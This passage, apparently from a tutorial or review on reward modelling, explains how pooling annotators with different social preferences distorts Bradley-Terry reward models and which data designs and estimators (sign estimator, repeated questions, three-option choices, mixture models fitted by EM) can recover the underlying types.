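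This condition suits random errors of judgement but not differences in social preferences. Everyone values (6, 6) at 6, so its gap is always zero apart from random error. The gap for (6, 12) is six times the person's deviation from the average alpha, and the gap for (6, 18) is twelve times that deviation, so the gaps are neither identically distributed nor independent. The fit may still get the ranking right, as it does in the 70/30 population, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking can be wrong even if most people choose the option with higher average utility in every pair.

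**A cycle in the 65/35 population.** Adding (6, 8) to the two original options produces a stranger result.

| Choice | Alpha −0.2 (65%) | Alpha 0.5 (35%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 12) over (6, 8) | 31% | 88% | 51.0% |
| (6, 8) over (6, 6) | 40% | 73% | 51.7% |
| (6, 6) over (6, 12) | 77% | 5% | 51.6% |

A majority chooses (6, 12) over (6, 8), (6, 8) over (6, 6), and (6, 6) over (6, 12). Each type has a consistent ranking, but the pooled choices go in a circle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Pukdee and colleagues state that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice shares only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers. Multiplying the odds around a circle must then give 1, but here it gives 1.19.

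With all three pairs equally common, (6, 8) has the highest Borda count, followed by (6, 6) and then (6, 12). Average utility puts (6, 12) first and (6, 6) last. The pooled reward model would therefore favour an option that is neither type's first choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this "mediocrity promotion". In its example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The pooled fit ranks medium summaries first, though they have the lowest average utility.

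Richer features would not remove a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish different answers, and richer features reduce it. The second comes from pooled preferences that no single score can fit, and richer features can increase it by revealing more cycles. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, a medium number of features often gave the lowest total error. The features in the money games are already complete, so all of the avoidable error there is of the second kind.

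The Borda count depends on which options people see, because it weights each opponent by how often that opponent appears. If (6, 8) makes up half of the options shown instead of a third, (6, 12) moves ahead of (6, 6) even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because (6, 12) is chosen over (6, 8) more often than (6, 6) is. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising a third option's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

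They looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These numbers depend on the strong assumption that everyone in a political group has the same utilities and that the group's answers reveal them. They show that rankings could plausibly change in ordinary opinion data, but probably don't measure how often rankings change in AI training.

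### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

No algorithm can, in general, recover average utility from comparisons that don't show who made each choice, even if the data are unlimited. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always choose the better option. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any choice rule that varies smoothly with utility, including the logistic rule, even with only two types of people and two options.

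In the 65/35 population, 48.4% choose (6, 12) over (6, 6), the same share as in a population where everyone has an alpha of −0.011. Average utility is higher for (6, 12) in the mixed population but for (6, 6) in the uniform one. An algorithm with only anonymous answers to this question gets identical data from both populations, so whichever option it ranks first, its ranking is wrong for one of them.

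An analyst can avoid the theorem's problem in money games. The theorem lets a person's utilities for different options be unrelated, but the two-weight function ties them together. Someone's answer about (6, 7) depends on the same alpha as her answer about (6, 12), so the analyst can learn the average alpha from very small gifts and apply it to large ones. This method recovers only the average, not the types behind it. It also requires the function to be right, and nobody has such a function for chatbot answers.

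Shirali and colleagues study how much an AI developer needs to know about annotators. With anonymous data, standard estimation methods cannot recover how much utilities vary between people. Knowing that two labels came from the same person is enough to estimate this variance approximately. If people often give the same answer twice but different people give different answers, the disagreement reflects different preferences rather than noise. Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct for the logistic function's curvature.

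The correction works poorly in the 70/30 population, even with the true variance. The logistic rule with the average alpha predicts that 59.9% would choose (6, 8) over (6, 6), and the true share is 59.2%. The corrected prediction of 57.9% is too low and further off. For (6, 12), the corrected prediction is 41%, but the true share is 68.1%. The formula leaves out the population's skew, which matters about as much as its variance.

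If every question has a label from every type, an exact method can recover the types' average utility difference using only the questions on which all types agree. Suppose two equally large types have alphas of 0.5 and −0.2, and one person of each type chooses between (6, 6) and (6, 12). Both choose (6, 12) 22.0% of the time and both choose (6, 6) 3.6% of the time. The log of the ratio of these frequencies is 1.8, which is exactly the sum of the two types' utility differences, 3 and −1.2. Half of that sum, 0.9, is the average utility difference.

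The method discards the other 74% of the answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, must waste data in this way to reach the right answer. In a test with three simulated types who preferred answers of different lengths, training only on unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But Shirali and colleagues produced those data by resampling each question until all three types agreed, which takes many more labels, so the comparison overstates the method's benefit.

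### How much average utility a pooled fit can lose

A wrong ranking matters little if the options are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of what a method chooses. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. With a distortion of 2, a method might deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

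They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If lambda is the choice sensitivity on that scale and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ / 2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This is 1.08 when lambda is 1 and 2.53 when lambda is 5. More reliable choices make things worse because they make a strong preference look much like a moderate one. When choices are very noisy, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so the choice shares are proportional to utility differences.

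The proof uses a small minority who value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value the special option at 0 and every other option at a tiny positive amount. With the right group sizes, choices between any two options split 50/50. The special option has the highest average utility, but no method can find it except by luck, because the split is the same for every pair.

A pooled fit has higher distortion than the best possible method. Gölz and colleagues showed that when lambda is large, its distortion is at least about lambda, which is roughly twice the minimum any method can achieve, and at most about a quarter of lambda squared. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to twice the minimum, or 5.07 when lambda is 5. So if developers simply deploy the top-ranked option, the loss has a limit that doesn't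 depend on the number of options.

The limit no longer holds when training must keep a language model close to its starting point, as it usually must. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three possible answers, a, b and c, in which nearly all comparisons involve c. Most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority loves b. The minority's votes let b beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a, although a has a much higher average utility. This does no harm if the model can answer c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the trained model must mostly answer a or b, and training favors b. The distortion can grow exponentially with lambda. If the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently, it can be unlimited.

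An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum distortion in all of these settings. It finds a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the training limits allow, without fitting scores. For the cycle in the 65/35 population, the mixture is 39% (6, 12), 38% (6, 8) and 23% (6, 6). Its average gain over (6, 6) is 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the pooled reward model's choice of (6, 8) and 0.27 for always giving (6, 12).

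These ratios are worst cases, and they depend on where utility equals zero, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities would leave every choice unchanged and bring the ratios close to 1. The ranking of methods seems more informative than the ratios.

### The sign estimator

A developer may still want one reward function that is easy to fit to ordinary data. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose changing only how the fit scores its errors. The standard fit matches the probability of each choice as closely as possible, while the sign estimator maximizes the number of choices predicted correctly, regardless of how confident each prediction is. In effect, it selects the utility function that agrees with the majority on as many comparisons as possible, giving more weight to lopsided majorities.

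The motivation is a bias in the standard fit. Aouad and colleagues show that if the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's individual weights. People who choose less predictably count for more in this average. Someone who feels strongly about most comparisons almost always gives the same answer and so has little influence.

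Suppose the questions in a money game vary both people's payoffs widely and independently. In the 50/50 population with alphas of 0.5 and −0.5, the inequity-averse type puts weights of 1.5 on her own payoff and −0.5 on the other person's, while surplus maximisers put 0.5 on each. Her utility differences are larger, so her choices count for less in the pooled fit. This bias makes the pooled alpha approach 0.19, while the sign estimator gives the true average of 0.

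It does so because this population meets the estimator's main assumption, that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If for every person above the average there is another equally far below it, the option with the higher average utility always wins a majority. Symmetry holds in the model economists most often use for varied preferences, in which people's weights follow a normal distribution. To recover the relative sizes of the weights, Aouad and colleagues also assume that the data include comparisons between nearly equal options that differ in every possible direction.

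The 65/35 population breaks the symmetry assumption, because the larger group's alpha is 0.245 below the average of 0.045 and the smaller group's is 0.455 above it. The majority chooses (6, 6) over (6, 12), so the sign estimator ranks (6, 6) first, as the pooled fit does. With only two options the methods always agree, because the pooled fit also ranks the majority's choice first. The sign estimator would get the right answer only if most of the gifts in the data were small, because the majority favours giving when the other person gains less than about 4.9 and opposes it above that.

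In the 70/30 population, the sign estimator errs the other way. A majority would give up any amount up to 4.17 to raise a richer person's payoff by 6, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.41, twice the average. When choices are very reliable, the majority choice matches the larger group's, so the estimator returns that group's alpha.

The sign estimator also fails on the example Aouad and colleagues use against the standard fit. In it, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the strong preference is worth 10 units, people still choose the first option 51% of the time, even though it is much worse on average. Both methods therefore wrongly rank the first option higher.

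Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer each of two chatbot responses, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The standard fit disagreed with this average on 11.6% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8.2%. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator, where 0 is a perfect match and 90 means no relation.

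When the team increased the variance of people's utilities twelvefold, making the differences between people about 3.5 times as large, disagreement rose to 18.2% for the standard fit and 11.2% for the sign estimator. A method that sorted people into two types beat the standard fit but not the sign estimator, and three or five types did worse than two. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the sign estimator evidently tolerates some asymmetry. But language models imitating survey respondents may disagree less sharply than real people do. The version of *The Sign Estimator* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds tests on real feedback datasets, where the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit.

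The method also needs more data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Most standard estimates need only four times as many, although a pooled fit converges to the wrong answer as data are added.

### Repeated questions and response times

Two other fixes recover average utility without assuming symmetry, by collecting more than a single choice from each person. Aiyer and Shao ask each person the same question several times. If a person picks the first option W times out of d, one of their methods assigns a score of H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The average score across people approaches the average utility difference, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

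In the 65/35 population, with (6, 12) as the first option, the expected average score is −0.007 with five repetitions and 0.014 with six. Six answers per person are enough to get the sign right, although the score is still far below the true average of 0.27. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed to rank the options grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. A more obvious method is to estimate each person's utilities within their allowed range and then average them, but the repetitions it needs grow with 1/Δ². These results assume that each answer is an independent draw. People who remember their last answer will tend to repeat it, which makes their preferences look stronger than they are.

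Echenique and colleagues use response times instead. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up randomly but drifts towards the better option, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary. The drift is faster when the utility difference is larger, while the choices alone still follow the logistic rule. In the 65/35 population, the surplus maximisers would take about two-thirds as long as the others, on average, to decide between (6, 6) and (6, 12). The estimator weights each choice according to its response time, so that the weighted choices average to the mean utility difference for any mix of people.

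The main assumption is that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. The method estimates this amount, called the boundary, from the data. If surplus maximisers decided faster because they needed less evidence, the basic method would overestimate the strength of their preferences. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, the method did as well as one given the boundary in advance, while estimates from choices alone stopped improving. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so developers can't apply the method to existing data.

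### Detecting disagreement with a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which aims to show where people disagree. The model learns a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, for example a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. The predicted chance that option A beats option B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds an independent draw from B's. Options that divide people should have a wide spread.

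R-squared is the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between the options' means rather than from spread within options. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. The r-squared was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria, even though it had no labels for which one each annotator used.

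The level of r-squared is harder to interpret than the drop. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over fixed utility levels, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data. So a value of 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and from a single instruction in the other. Ordinary inconsistency also widens the spread, so a wide spread could mean that people disagree or that each person is unsure.

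Even a correct estimate of the spread in utilities does not identify the types in the population. In the 70/30 population, the utility of (6, 12) has a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 2.7. A normal distribution with these values peaks at 7.2, but nobody values the option near that. Surplus maximisers value it at 9 and inequity-averse people at 3.

The spreads also omit the correlations between people's utilities for different options. Everyone in this population prefers (6, 12) to (5, 12), because it pays them more and the other person the same. But the utility of (5, 12) has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and independent draws from normal distributions with the true means and spreads favour (6, 12) only 57.5% of the time. The model in effect compares one person's utility for (6, 12) with another person's utility for (5, 12). For the same reason, it cannot use someone's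 choice of (5, 6) over (6, 12) to predict that she would also turn down (6, 18).

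## What data are needed to tell the types apart

The 70/30 population of surplus maximisers and inequity-averse people chooses (6, 12) over (6, 6) 68.1% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone has an alpha of 0.126. If each person answers only this question, and only once, adding respondents will never distinguish the two populations. The analyst has to ask different questions, or ask the same people more than once.

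### Opposite weights cancel out

Answers to every possible two-option question may not be enough to tell the types apart, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an option's features (in a money game, the two payoffs) and that choices follow the logistic rule. In their example, half the population has some set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. If option A is worth d more units of utility than option B to someone in one half, it is worth d less to someone in the other half. Their probabilities of choosing A are σ(d) and σ(−d), where σ is the logistic function, and these add up to 1. The population therefore splits 50/50 on every question, as it would if everyone chose at random.

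Here the analyst can easily learn the average utility, because the two halves cancel to zero, but cannot tell the types apart. This is a different failure from the impossibility of learning average utility.

Expanding the logistic curve around 50% shows why. If each person's utility difference d is small,

share choosing A = 1/2 + (average of d) / 4 − (average of d³) / 48 + …

Only odd powers appear because the curve is symmetric. The choice shares therefore depend on the average of d and the average of its cube, but not on the average of its square, which would measure how much people differ. The contributions of two people with opposite weights cancel in every odd power.

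Money games can have the same problem. When the chooser's own payoff is the same in both options, only alpha affects the choice. A population split evenly between alphas of 0.5 and −0.5 therefore divides 50/50 on every such question, and so does an entirely selfish population.

### Adding a third option

A choice among three options can separate these two populations, even if each person chooses only once. With more than two options, the logistic rule makes the chance of choosing each option proportional to exp(λ × utility). Suppose people with λ = 1 choose among (6, 6), (6, 9) and (6, 12).

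| | (6, 6) | (6, 9) | (6, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 78.6% |
| Alpha −0.5 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Half of each | 41.2% | 17.5% | 41.2% |
| Everyone selfish | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The middle option is nobody's favourite in the split population, so few people choose it. No population with a single alpha could produce this pattern, because (6, 9) always has a utility between those of the other two. For small differences, the middle option's share is about 1/3 − (average of d²) / 9, where d is the utility difference between neighbouring options. The two-option shares had no such squared term.

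Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) prove the general result in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to AI training. One choice per person, from infinitely many people, determines the whole distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

- Each choice has at least three options.
- The options' features vary in every direction, and some choices are between nearly identical options. In a money game, the two payoffs must vary separately, so a design with a fixed total fails.
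- People's weights are unrelated to the options they see. This can fail if chatbot users write their own prompts, because the prompts may reflect what the users value.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of all powers of the weights to determine their distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition.

The proof also assumes that the logistic rule is exactly right. Since the rule fits poorly when people choose among dozens of similar splits, an analyst should offer people three clearly different options.

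Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who each made one choice, picking a phrase that suited their personality. The people were of three types, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the first two types had exactly opposite weights. The team's method, which finds the types and trains a model for each, predicted the opposed types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy from two-option choices, and 58.4% for both from three-option choices. Accuracy for the remaining type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on much more data, with the true types known, reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra information in any three-option choice, rather than from solving the problem of opposite weights.

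### Why most money choices escape the problem

Almost nobody has the exact opposite of a surplus maximiser's weights, which would mean wanting less money for oneself as well as for the other person. Preferences therefore stop cancelling out when the questions vary the chooser's own payoff. This is why the 50/50 population and a selfish one choose differently between (5, 6) and (6, 12).

Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, proved that knowing the sign of one weight can be enough to recover the whole distribution of weights from a single two-option choice per person. To illustrate their argument, suppose each person is offered a move from (20, 20) to (20 − c, 20 + d), which costs her c and gives the other person d. She accepts if c is below the most she would pay, which is d × alpha / (1 − alpha) plus an error.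 Offering different people different values of c, with d fixed, shows what share of the population would pay more than each value.

The next table does this for a gift of 6.

| Cost to the chooser | Accept, 70/30 population | Accept, everyone at alpha 0.126 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (she gains 2) | 84% | 92% |
| 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 62% | 27% |
| 4 | 51% | 6% |

The two populations match when the gift is free and differ sharply when it costs something. Offering a gift of a different size rules out another explanation of the middle column, that everyone has the same alpha and an oddly shaped error. Surplus maximisers' maximum prices centre on 6 for a gift of 6 and on 12 for a gift of 12. Inequity-averse people's prices centre on −2 and −4, so they must receive 2 or 4 themselves before they will let the other person gain. The distance between the groups doubles from 8 to 16. If everyone had the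 same alpha, a larger gift would shift all prices equally and leave their spread unchanged.

*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) describes the same result geometrically. Multiplying all of a person's weights and her error by a positive number changes none of her choices, so only their direction matters, and each person can be represented as a point on a sphere. Two-option choices reveal only how much more common each direction is than its opposite. If everyone lies in one half of the sphere, which is called the half-space condition, no two people have opposite directions, so this difference gives the whole distribution. In a money game, the condition holds if everyone wants more for herself, which in the two-weight function means an alpha below 1.

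Gautier and Kitamura point out that the condition is testable. A simple check in a money game is to offer a choice between (12 − c, 12) and (12, 12). As c grows, the share choosing the smaller payoff should fall to zero. The check is worth making because a minority of the choosers in Stanley and colleagues' study had a negative estimated weight on their own payoff.

The theorem assumes that the error does not depend on the offer. The error can otherwise have any distribution, not just the logistic one, and people with different weights can have different errors. If people make more mistakes when the stakes are higher or the payoffs are harder to compare, the analyst may mistake the extra scatter for variation in alpha. With one answer per person, the error also mixes momentary slips with lasting tendencies, such as a habit of choosing the option on the left.

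The offers must also vary continuously and without limit, which no experimenter can afford. If we assume the noise is logistic, large offers are unnecessary. As long as no two people have opposite weights, the averages of the odd powers in principle determine the distribution, even when all the offers are small. In practice, this would take far more data than the 9,000 or so answers needed just to find which of (6, 7) and (6, 6) the 65/35 population favours. An experimenter would do better to offer a wide range of prices and ask each person several questions.

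### Asking the same person twice

In the 70/30 population, someone asked twice to choose between (6, 6) and (6, 12) changes her answer 9.0% of the time, because each type picks its preferred option 95.3% of the time. Two people chosen at random disagree 43.4% of the time. In the uniform population with the same pooled share, the rates of changed answers and disagreement are both 43.4%. Asking 30 people twice would produce about 3 changed answers in the 70/30 population and about 13 in the uniform one.

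*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this comparison into a measure. It scores one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and defines persistent disagreement as the variance across people of the average score each would have over many repetitions. It proves that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with herself, equals half this variance. In the 70/30 population, the surplus maximisers average 0.905 and the inequity-averse people −0.905, so the variance is 0.688. Half of that is 0.344, which matches the gap between 43.4% and 9.0%.

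Like Aiyer and Shao's method, the formula fails if people remember their first answer. If half of the uniform population repeated their first answer, the rate of changed answers would fall to 21.7%, and the analyst would wrongly infer persistent disagreement. Spacing out the repeated questions or changing the payoffs slightly should reduce the problem.

The gap also provides little information about what the types are. Suppose 65% of people have an alpha of 0.70 and 35% have an alpha of −0.34. This population has the same pooled share as the 70/30 population, 68.1%, and the same rates of disagreement between and within people. With two types, a single question has three unknowns (each type's choice rate and the share of one type), but two answers per person supply only two independent numbers.

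A third repetition would supply the missing number, but the difference is small: 60.5% of the 70/30 population would choose (6, 12) all three times, compared with 62.2% of the other. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 3,000 people. A new question works much better, because only 35% of the 70/30 population would move from (20, 20) to (14, 26), compared with 60% of the other. Varying the price is therefore a good way to measure weights, though repeating a question is still useful for measuring noise.

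### Linking answers to different questions

An analyst who knows which answers came from the same person can also see how those answers correlate. In the 70/30 population, 30% of people choose (6, 6) over (6, 18), but among those who earlier chose (5, 6) over (6, 12), 92% do. In a uniform population, the earlier answer would not predict the later one. The pooled fits and independent spreads in the previous section could not represent this correlation.

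With enough answers, each person's own weights become identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely. Chidambaram and colleagues show that identifying the weights requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are weights, with each choice probability known. For a chooser who is never ahead, two comparisons are enough to find lambda and alpha. Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing (6, 12) are 3 against (6, 6) and 3.5 against (5, 6). The first log-odds equal 6 × lambda × alpha, so lambda × alpha is 0.5. The extra 0.5 in the second comes from one more unit of the person's own payoff, so lambda × (1 − alpha) is also 0.5. Adding the two gives a lambda of 1, so alpha is 0.5.

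Nobody can measure a person's log-odds exactly from a few answers, so real experiments need many more than two answers per person. This is still manageable for a model with two or three parameters. But Chidambaram and colleagues note that a realistic reward model has so many features that each annotator would have to answer an impractical number of varied questions. Estimating a few types is a compromise that requires fewer answers from each person, because researchers can pool the answers of people of the same type.

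### Letting people say they are indifferent

A selfish person is indifferent between (6, 6) and (6, 12), so whichever she chooses can be mistaken for a preference she doesn't have. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many people could be indifferent given only the pooled share of choices, assuming that indifferent people choose either option with equal probability. With 68.1% choosing (6, 12), between 0% and 64% of the population could be indifferent. At the upper limit, everyone who has a preference chooses (6, 12), as do half of the indifferent people.

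By the same calculation, as many as 62% of the choosers in Charness and Rabin's similar Berkeley experiment could have been selfish, if all the others wanted to help.

Repeated answers alone don't identify indifferent people, because an indifferent person changes her answer half the time, just as a very careless person with a real preference does. An "indifferent" button measures the share of indifferent people directly, but it cannot on its own show whether the remaining disagreement is lasting or momentary. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an analyst needs both repeated answers and the button to measure the overall direction of preference, persistent disagreement and the indifferent share.

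When annotators disagree, the right response is to average their answers if the disagreement is noise, personalise if it is persistent, and ask more questions if many people have no preference. Simulations covered all three cases with the same pooled shares, using 512 single answers per question and up to 64 more of each new kind of data (repeats and answers with an indifferent option). The method reliably picked the right response only when it had both new kinds. With repeats alone, it could recognise persistent disagreement but confused indifference with the other cases. With the indifferent option alone, it could not tell noise from persistent disagreement. The simulations were built to match the theory, so they don't show how real people would use the indifferent option.

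Some people may press a "no preference" button to save effort or to avoid looking selfish. Others may have a slight preference that they don't think is worth stating. Saravanan and colleagues' measure groups together ties, refusals and options that people can't compare, although these mean different things. In a money game, the experimenter can at least make the button's meaning clear by having a computer pick one of the two options at random when someone presses it. An analyst can then model the answers with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these extensions, including two from 1967 and 1970.

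### Types without a utility function

Researchers who study films, election candidates or chatbot answers usually have no payoffs from which to calculate utility. They can let each type have its own score for every option. This avoids choosing the wrong utility function, but it adds many unknowns. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

With two types and n options, each type has n − 1 free scores, because adding a constant to all of a type's scores changes nothing. The types' shares add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Two-option choices supply one number for each pair of options. Four options therefore give 6 numbers for 7 unknowns, which is too few, while five options give 10 numbers for 9 unknowns.

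In this case the equations nearly always have a unique solution, although having enough equations does not guarantee one. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable with five or more options, even if nobody records who made which choice. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them. The proof rewrites the choice shares as polynomial equations, uses algebra software to count the solutions in one example, and then applies a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend that count to almost all other cases.

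Zhang and colleagues describe an exception to generic identifiability, using two populations that each contain two equally large types. In the first population, one type likes options A and B, and the other dislikes both by the same amount. In the second, one type likes A and dislikes B, and the other has the reverse tastes. Everyone is neutral about the other options. Because the two types in each population have opposite scores, choices between any two options split 50/50 in both populations, so these shares can't tell the two populations apart.

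Near-opposites are hard to detect in practice, though exact opposites may be rare. If 51% of people have an alpha of 0.5 and 49% have an alpha of −0.5, the choice between (6, 6) and (6, 12) splits 50.9% to 49.1%. An analyst would need about 12,000 answers to distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors, and many more to show that it comes from two strongly opposed types rather than one nearly selfish type. Generic identifiability does not determine how much data an analyst needs near an exception.

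The theorem also doesn't automatically cover money games. It applies to almost all scores when each score can vary freely, but the two-weight function makes the scores depend on one another. The scores it allows form a set of measure zero, so they could all be exceptions to the theorem. The half-space condition is safer to rely on in money games.

Full rankings carry more information, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same person. They are usually modelled with Plackett-Luce, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a person picks the best option by the logistic rule, then the best of those left, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that k types are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two types therefore need at least four options, and four are enough without exception. Three types need at least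 six. The paper also proves generic identifiability for rankings of six or more options. This result covers up to two types with six options, six with eight and 24 with ten.

Zhao and colleagues use these limits to question a published analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Four types are not identifiable with so few candidates, and the generic identifiability result doesn't cover this case either. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. They don't show that such a set exists, but until someone rules it out, the analysis doesn't establish that the four blocs are real groups of voters.

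People need not rank everything. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that any of these is enough for two types and four or more options:

- each person's top three, in order
- some people's top two, plus two-option choices
- single choices from sets of two, three and four options
- rankings of sets of four

Varying the size of the choice set works because it reveals people's second choices without asking them for a ranking. Suppose 30% of people choose B from A, B, C and D, and 45% choose B after the experimenter removes A. The extra 15% must be people who rank A first and B second.

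Zhao and Xia also prove that choices from sets of at most three options are not enough to identify two types in every case. This is consistent with the theorem about three options because Fox and colleagues assume a known utility function and options whose features vary continuously, whereas Zhao and Xia consider a fixed list of options with free scores. Zhang and colleagues add that, for a fixed list of at least four options, choices from sets of three still identify two types generically.

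### What each kind of data can recover

The table assumes that the utility function is right and that the questions cover a suitable range of prices. The first five rows concern choices in which the chooser is never ahead. Recovering beta requires similar questions in which she is never behind.

| Data | What an analyst can recover | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous choice between two options, own payoff the same in both | Average alpha, from small gifts | Opposite alphas look like selfishness |
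| One anonymous choice between two options, both payoffs varying | The distribution of alpha, if everyone wants more for herself and noise doesn't depend on the offer | Needs a very wide range of offers, or logistic noise and very large samples |
| One anonymous choice among three options | The distribution of weights, including opposite ones | Depends on the logistic rule |
| The same question twice, answers linked | How much disagreement is persistent | Does not show the number of types or their weights |
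| Several different questions, answers linked | Types and their shares, and each person's weights if she answers enough questions | Costs more per person |
| An "indifferent" option | The share of people with no preference on that question | Does not separate noise from lasting differences |
| Anonymous choices between two options, at least five options in total, free scores | Two types, except in special cases | Near-opposite types need very large samples |
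| Rankings of at least four options, free scores | Two types, with no exceptions | Three types need at least six options |

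## Estimating a mixture of types

When the data show which answers came from the same person, an analyst can look for types without knowing who belongs to which. A finite mixture model assumes that everyone belongs to one of K types. It estimates each type's utility function and members together, because fitting the utility function requires knowing who the members are, and working out who probably belongs to the type requires knowing its utility function.

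### The likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that those parameters give to the choices people actually made. For person i, who made choices c₁, c₂ and so on, it is:

L_i = Σ_k share_k × P(c₁ | type k) × P(c₂ | type k) × …

Each P comes from the logistic choice rule with type k's own alpha, beta and lambda. The analyst chooses the shares and parameters that maximize the sum of ln(L_i) over all people. With three types, the analyst estimates only 11 numbers (three parameters for each type and two free shares), however many people take part.

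In the 70/30 population of surplus maximisers (alpha 0.5) and inequity-averse people (alpha −0.5), the probability that someone picks (6, 6) over (6, 12) twice is 0.3 × 0.953² + 0.7 × 0.047², or 0.27. The formula multiplies the probabilities of a person's choices within each type before averaging over types, because a person keeps the same type throughout. Averaging over types separately for each choice would give 0.319², or 0.10.

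Bland's tutorial chapter *Mixture models*, which includes code, calls the second version a "toolbox" model. It suits people who switch between ways of deciding, and its shares are proportions of decisions, not of people. When each person gives only one answer, the two versions are identical, so the data cannot show whether types belong to people or to decisions.

### The EM algorithm

The standard way to maximise this likelihood is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing who belongs to each type and re-estimating the types.

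1. **Start values.** Choose K, then guess each type's share and parameters.
2. **Probability of membership.** For each person and type, multiply the type's share by the probability that this type would make all of the person's choices. Divide by the total over all types.
3. **Weighted re-estimation.** Refit each type's parameters to everyone's choices, counting each person in proportion to her probability of belonging to that type. With two-option questions, this is a weighted logistic regression.
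4. **New shares.** Set each type's share to the average probability of belonging to it.
5. **Stopping.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood barely rises. It never falls from one round to the next.
6. **Restarts.** Run the whole procedure again from many different start values and keep the fit with the highest log-likelihood.

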